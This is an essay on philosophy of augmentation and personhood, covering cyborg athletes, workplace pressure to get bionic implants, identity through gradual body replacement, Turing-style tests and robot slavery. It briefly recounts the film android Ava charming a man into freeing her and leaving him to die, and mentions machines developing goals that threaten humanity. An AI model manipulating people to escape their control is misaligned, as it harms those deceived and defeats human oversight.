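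The best reply to Sandel is that credit depends on how much the device leaves for the athlete to do. We praise racing drivers as well as their engineers because the drivers still have to judge the corners. Pistorius likewise deserves credit because he had to train for years and supply all the power himself. Sandel's batter is an extreme case because the chips leave almost nothing to judge. LaBossiere could handle it by adding a question about control to his two tests, much as the Cybathlon did when it banned remote steering. But that would show only that the athlete had done something. It wouldn't satisfy someone who shares Sandel's deeper worry and thinks people should appreciate the abilities they were born with.

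### The race for a job

Outside sport, LaBossiere mentions that poor people might be unable to compete with the augmented rich, and that people might have to upgrade to keep up. In the bionics essay he calls these dangers material for science fiction and doesn't discuss them further. He doesn't discuss them in his essay on exoskeletons in sport either.

Even in sport, separate leagues would not remove all the pressure. *Cyborg-athletes, Pressurization and Integrity of Sport* (Škerbić and Greguric, 2023) cites Gregor Wolbring's prediction that the Olympics could split into divisions, from athletes with bionic parts down to people in shorts and T-shirts. The bionic athletes would get the money and the television audience. An unaugmented runner could still compete fairly, but she might need another job to fund her running.

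A separate league for unaugmented people doesn't work in a labour market. Spectators pay to watch a contest, so they may enjoy one between unaugmented people, but someone who orders a parcel doesn't much care whether the person who packed it had bionic arms. A hospital patient might prefer an augmented surgeon with steadier hands, and it would be odd to tell him to choose an unaugmented one out of fairness.

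Suppose a warehouse pays 20 cents for each box that a worker moves. Amal and Bea each move 100 boxes an hour and earn $20. Bea can afford $40,000 for bionic arms, which let her move 150 boxes an hour and earn $30. The extra $10 an hour covers the price of the arms after 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. If most workers then get the arms, the warehouse may cut the rate to 14 cents. Bea would then earn $21 an hour, only $1 more than before the surgery, and Amal would earn $14. A separate warehouse for people with natural arms would have to charge more for the same work, and most customers would go elsewhere.

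Nobody has forced Amal to have surgery. Škerbić and Greguric argue that "pressure" is a better word than "coercion" for what enhanced athletes do to their rivals, and they note that hard training puts pressure on rivals too. The distinction is useful but not very reassuring, because Amal may lose her flat if she refuses, whereas an athlete who refuses an implant may lose a medal. Surgery, unlike harder training, would also require her to give up two healthy arms.

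LaBossiere's forklift comparison, with its call to regulate working hours, suggests how he might respond. An employer normally buys the forklift, and the driver leaves it at work. If employers supplied exoskeletons on the same terms, poor workers could use them as easily as rich ones. Implants are different because the worker has to undergo surgery and may have to pay for it. A law against employers demanding surgery would be consistent with his approach, though this is an inference from what he says about hours. Such a law would not help Amal if her employer paid by the box without demanding surgery.

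A government could pay for the arms instead, which would solve the problem of access for any poor worker who wanted them. But more of Amal's rivals would then have them, so she would face more pressure if she preferred to keep her own arms.

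## When a cyborg stops being human, and what makes a being a person

Ines, the woman in the earlier example who replaced her eyes and then most of her body, still has a living brain at seventy. Suppose she gradually replaces that too. LaBossiere sets no point at which she would stop being human, either in the bionics essay, which mentions only cyberpsychosis on this question, or in his essays on mind uploading and machine minds. He says a good deal about what makes a being a person, but mostly when discussing robots.

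### Three possible thresholds

The bionics essay describes cyberpsychosis as the result of becoming "more machine than human", which suggests counting parts, but someone would first have to decide what to count. Kelly (2017), in *Are you a Cyborg?*, sets aside external technologies such as computers and concentrates on implanted devices. This is sensible, since otherwise anyone driving a car would count as mostly machine. But counting only implants still gives strange results. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, or 2% of a 70-kilogram body. If Ines replaced everything except her brain, she would be 98% machine and still remember her wedding. Her friends might well say that she had gone if surgeons instead replaced only her brain with a computer, even though she would be 98% living tissue. Giving the brain extra weight would avoid this result, but it would also mean that the percentage of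 machine parts is not what matters.

The Cyberpunk game uses the loss of human feeling instead. In *Cyberpunk 2020*, the 1990 edition, each character has an Empathy score and a Humanity score ten times as large. A mechanical arm or leg lowers Humanity by the total of two dice, which is seven on average. The character loses a point of Empathy for every ten points of Humanity lost. At zero, the character becomes a cyberpsycho, and the player has to hand the character over to the referee.

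Suppose two characters each replace all four limbs and, with average rolls, lose seven Humanity points per operation. A character who starts with an Empathy of 8 has 80 Humanity, loses 28 and still has an Empathy of 6. A character who starts with an Empathy of 2 has only 20 Humanity and goes mad at the third limb. The threshold therefore depends on how much empathy a character starts with.

This is a good rule for a game, because it makes players give something up for power. Nobody has shown that artificial limbs make real people callous, and LaBossiere doesn't claim that they do. Even if a device destroyed its owner's empathy, the owner would still be human. LaBossiere discusses human psychopaths, who lack empathy and remorse, in his essays on the film *Ex Machina*. In the film, an android called Ava charms a young man into freeing her and then leaves him to die. He thinks people would need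 to test such machines for emotions and ethics as well as for thought, because it matters whether someone is merely using you. A lack of empathy is a reason to fear a cyberpsycho, but a court that tried him for murder would still be treating him as a person.

Ines might also cease to exist and be replaced by somebody else. The transhumanist philosopher Max More, whose doctoral thesis *The Diachronic Self* (1995) discusses identity through augmentation, holds that a person continues through psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and values. Ines could therefore change a great deal and still be Ines, particularly if she made the changes for her own reasons. On this view, a mood implant that wiped out everything she cared about would threaten her survival more than a metal body would. Eric Olson disagrees because he thinks each of us is a human animal. An animal can't turn into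 a computer, so if Olson is right, Ines can't either, even if the computer has her memories.

LaBossiere raises a different problem for More in his essay on mind uploading. John Locke held that a person is her consciousness, which LaBossiere roughly equates with her memory. If so, a machine with Ines's memories would be Ines. But engineers who could copy her memories once could copy them ten times, and ten beings can't all be Ines. LaBossiere concludes that if a mind can be copied, it can't be what makes someone the particular person she is, and that the copy would be a "technological doppelganger". He leaves open the possibility that a mind could move into a machine rather than be copied into it. He also allows that the Buddha may have been right and there is no self to upload.

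There is only one Ines at every stage of gradual replacement, but LaBossiere's argument still seems to apply. It depends on whether copying is possible, and engineers who can build one artificial brain for her can presumably build two. Taken strictly, the argument would mean that her memories and character never made her Ines. A defender of More can reply that she survives as long as only one being carries on her life, and that a second brain nobody has built does her no harm. This is the more plausible view, though it oddly implies that her survival could depend on whether someone builds a second brain in another room.

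Whichever view is right, identity does not set the limit of being human. If Ines did not survive, whoever woke up in her bed could still be a person, and might even be human. In *Will We Know Them When We Meet Them?*, Turner argues that "human" and "person" are so loosely defined that some cyborgs and robots could count as persons, depending on how "person" is defined. He thinks working out how to recognise them is more important and much harder.

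### The Cartesian test

LaBossiere takes his way of recognising a person from Descartes. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* reproduces the passage of the *Discourse on Method* (1637) in which Descartes allowed that a machine could produce words. It might ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out when you touch it in another. But he thought no machine could arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest human can. LaBossiere calls this the Cartesian test. In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if people can't tell it from a human in a typed conversation. LaBossiere regards this as the same idea applied to machines.

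Descartes wanted to know which beings have minds. LaBossiere adds that a being that truly talks should have the moral status of a person. He admits that a robot might pass the test and still lack awareness, but says the same is true of other people. He can see what they do but can't feel their pain, so he infers that they have minds because they behave as he does. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. He argues that if behaviour is good enough evidence of a mind in a neighbour, it is good enough in a robot, and that rejecting it would be mere prejudice in favour of the organic. In his view, a being's status depends on its intelligence, not on whether it is silicon or carbon.

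This fits the theory of mind called functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. LaBossiere compares minds to computers with Intel and AMD processors, which are physically different but run the same software. His case doesn't rest entirely on functionalism, because he also argues that even if human minds are immaterial, it is no stranger for a machine to have an immaterial mind than for a body to have one. Some religious readers object that robots lack souls. He replies that there is no evidence for souls in humans and that there will be equally little for souls in robots. That won't persuade a believer who accepts human souls on the authority of scripture, but it is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have evidence.

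The argument from other minds is weaker than LaBossiere suggests. He points out that he hasn't cut his acquaintances open, so for all he knows they are machines. But surgeons have opened many people and found similar brains, and his acquaintances had parents and grew up as he did. He has this evidence about his neighbour as well as her behaviour, whereas with a robot he would have only its behaviour. The robot might still have a mind, but it isn't prejudice to be less sure that it does.

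### Owning a robot

If a robot could be a person, it could also be a slave. LaBossiere defines slavery as owning a person. He rejects defining it as unpaid labour, because the Ottoman sultan's Janissaries were slaves, yet they drew wages and ranked above many free subjects. His running shoes aren't slaves because they lack the necessary moral status, but a robot that passed his test would have it. He finds it ironic that the closer manufacturers come to making a perfect humanlike companion robot, the more clearly it would be wrong to sell it. He regards present robots as mere objects, but borrows Kant's argument about animals to suggest that cruelty even to an object may be wrong if it makes the owner crueller to people.

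The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that robot servants need not be slaves, because engineers could design them to want to serve, and then nobody would be forcing them. By LaBossiere's definition, however, an owned person is a slave even if he enjoys the work. LaBossiere also doubts that a machine programmed to "consent" would really be consenting. This is a good point, but humans don't choose their basic desires either, and a woman who loves nursing because of how her parents raised her still consents to be a nurse. The robot's case may be different because its makers would give it the desire to serve in order to sell it.

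Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, rejects the whole approach. She argues that people own robots completely and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, so nobody should describe robots as persons or hold them responsible for what they do. In her view, humanising robots dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, for instance, the company shouldn't be able to blame the robot. LaBossiere could accept her view of present robots. However, she takes ownership as the starting point, while he thinks that if a robot had all the abilities of a person, those abilities would make owning it wrong. But both views give manufacturers a reason not to build such a robot.

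### From the cyborg to the robot

LaBossiere's views on bionics and on robots can be joined in a single argument:

1. Ines is a person before her first operation.
2. Replacing one part of her, while leaving all her mental abilities as they were, doesn't stop her being a person.
3. So she is still a person when no living part is left.
4. A factory could build a robot with the same parts and the same abilities.
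5. If Ines is a person and the robot isn't, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
6. There is no such difference, so the robot is a person too.

This argument is an inference from LaBossiere's premises. He doesn't make it in his essays on bionics or robots, where he approaches robots by comparing them with other people. He accepts replacing healthy parts, says that intelligence matters and physical composition doesn't, and finds no relevant difference between an intelligent robot and a human except that one is manufactured and the other natural. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defend the fifth premise in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* and conclude that some possible machines would deserve the same moral consideration as humans.

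The engineering in the case of Ines is more far-fetched than the ambition behind it. According to *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism*, transhumanists hope that people will eventually upload their minds or gradually replace their nervous systems with artificial components. One motive is to live longer, since brains decay.

One objection to the argument is that small steps can add up. Someone who keeps taking single grains of sand from a heap eventually has no heap. Likewise, if each of a thousand operations removed a thousandth of what makes Ines a person, none of it would be left after the last one. The second premise is meant to prevent this by keeping her abilities constant, so that each operation removes nothing. That answers the objection if abilities are all that matters, but not if something else, such as consciousness, could be lost while her abilities stayed the same.

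David Chalmers has argued that Ines would very probably remain conscious throughout the replacement of her neurons. Suppose that each artificial neuron passes on exactly the signals that the old one did. If her experience faded gradually, she would still say halfway through that the sunset was as vivid as ever, and she would be badly mistaken despite reasoning perfectly well. If her experience stopped all at once, replacing one tiny cell would have ended it. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe. People can be wrong about their own experience, and some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind. But those patients also walk into furniture, whereas Ines would behave normally.

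Another possible difference is that Ines has a human past and the robot doesn't. Because of that past, she has a husband and debts, and has made promises. If being human depends on having human parents, she may still be human, while the robot never was. But it is hard to see why a being would need a human past to be a person. If Ines lost every memory and nobody could find out where she came from, it would still be wrong to sell her. Her past matters more as evidence of consciousness. We know she was conscious before the operations, so we need only ask whether they changed that. We would have no such starting point with the robot.

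### Whether consciousness needs biology

Some philosophers and scientists think that the robot would lack consciousness because of what it is made of. Ned Block distinguishes the computations that a brain carries out from the biological mechanisms that carry them out, such as the electrical and chemical signals between neurons. Most theories of consciousness are only about the computations. Block thinks that the mechanisms may be necessary too, in which case a machine could do everything Ines can do without feeling anything. He also points out that a simple animal is a better candidate for consciousness than an advanced computer if the mechanisms matter most, but a worse one if the computations do.

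The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects consciousness with life. He thinks brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and that feelings have their basis in that function. He thinks a computer simulation of a brain may not feel anything, just as a simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet. He also doubts that anyone could make a perfect silicon neuron, because a living neuron's activity is closely tied to keeping itself alive. If he is right, Chalmers's thought experiment can't be set up as described, because the first replacement would change what Ines's brain does.

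*Hard Questions About AI* sets out a short argument by Bill Vallicella for a stronger claim, that no AI system could be sentient. His premises are that all sentient beings are biologically alive and that no AI system could be alive. The conclusion follows, but the first premise assumes most of what he needs to prove. Every sentient being anyone has met so far is alive, but until recently there were no non-living candidates.

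Jeremy Pober and Schwitzgebel reply to views of this kind by considering aliens. If other intelligent species have evolved elsewhere, it would be a remarkable coincidence if only the ones built like us were conscious. Some of them may well have nothing like human neurons, so consciousness probably doesn't depend on having neurons. This is a good reason to doubt that human biology is special, but it is weaker against Seth's view, because the aliens would presumably still be alive.

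The dispute leaves LaBossiere's second premise uncertain for the brain, but not for the rest of the body. Nobody in it thinks that Ines loses consciousness when she loses her legs. The dispute also matters more on some accounts of personhood than on others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, try to avoid the question of sentience. They use John Rawls's idea that a person has two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth pursuing in life. This account would suit LaBossiere, who also puts abilities first, but it requires much more than the ability to converse. It also leaves unclear what would be wrong with torturing a person who couldn't feel it.

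### Machines that talk

Descartes thought that no machine would pass his test, so he never had to decide what to do with one that did. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published results from a version of Turing's test. Each interrogator chatted by text with a human and a machine for five minutes and then said which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike character, interrogators chose it 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored 21%, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

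Whether GPT-4.5 is a person surely doesn't depend on whether it received those instructions. The result is easier to understand if Turing's test measures how well a machine passes for human. Descartes's test requires sensible replies to whatever anyone says, so a machine that readily admits to being a machine can pass it while failing Turing's. LaBossiere tends to treat the two tests as one, but the difference matters because today's language models come very close to doing what Descartes thought impossible.

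LaBossiere doesn't accept that language models are persons. In an essay prompted by a customer who got a company's chatbot to swear and insult the company, he granted that ChatGPT could rival college students at writing papers. But he said that it only seemed skilled with language, and that no machine had yet passed Turing's test. Jones and Bergen's experiment has made that last claim out of date. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that other people accept that language models have passed but still deny that they are intelligent. LaBossiere could take that position, but he would then need to explain why passing isn't enough.

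In 2014 LaBossiere proposed a "trolling test", in which a program has to provoke people online as skilfully as a human troll. In a later version of the essay, he is confident that current language models could do it with the right prompts, "although they would lack the true soul of the troll". The remark is a joke, but it only works if a machine can behave just like a troll and still lack something, which is a claim he rejects when his critics make it about robots.

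His essay on robots and slavery sets a higher standard than conversation. A machine must consistently show the capacities of a known person, namely LaBossiere himself, and he says no machine can do so yet. This standard lets him deny that a chatbot is a person without relying on the fact that it is made of silicon. But he doesn't list the capacities, so it is hard to tell which of them a particular machine lacks or when a better machine would qualify.

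Pober and Schwitzgebel offer a better reason for caution. If designers build a machine to imitate the outward signs of a mind, those signs are weaker evidence that it has one, because the imitation would explain them anyway. Language models learn from human writing, so they would talk fluently about pain whether or not they felt any. This doubt doesn't extend to LaBossiere's neighbours, because nobody built them to imitate him. He could accept this argument and still hold that a silicon being can be a person, but he would have to admit that how a machine came to talk affects how strong its talk is as evidence of a mind.

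People may therefore encounter machines whose moral status they can't determine. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise engineers to avoid making them, and to design machines so that users' reactions match the machines' real moral status. *Debatable AI Persons* considers what to do if engineers make them anyway. Giving such machines full rights could require great sacrifices, and could be dangerous if the machines developed goals that threatened humanity, while treating them as property could be a serious wrong. One compromise is to protect them roughly as the law protects dogs. LaBossiere's Cartesian test has only two results, person and thing, so it doesn't allow this compromise. But he already accepts an intermediate status for animals, since he thinks it is wrong to treat them as property and doesn't call most of them slaves.
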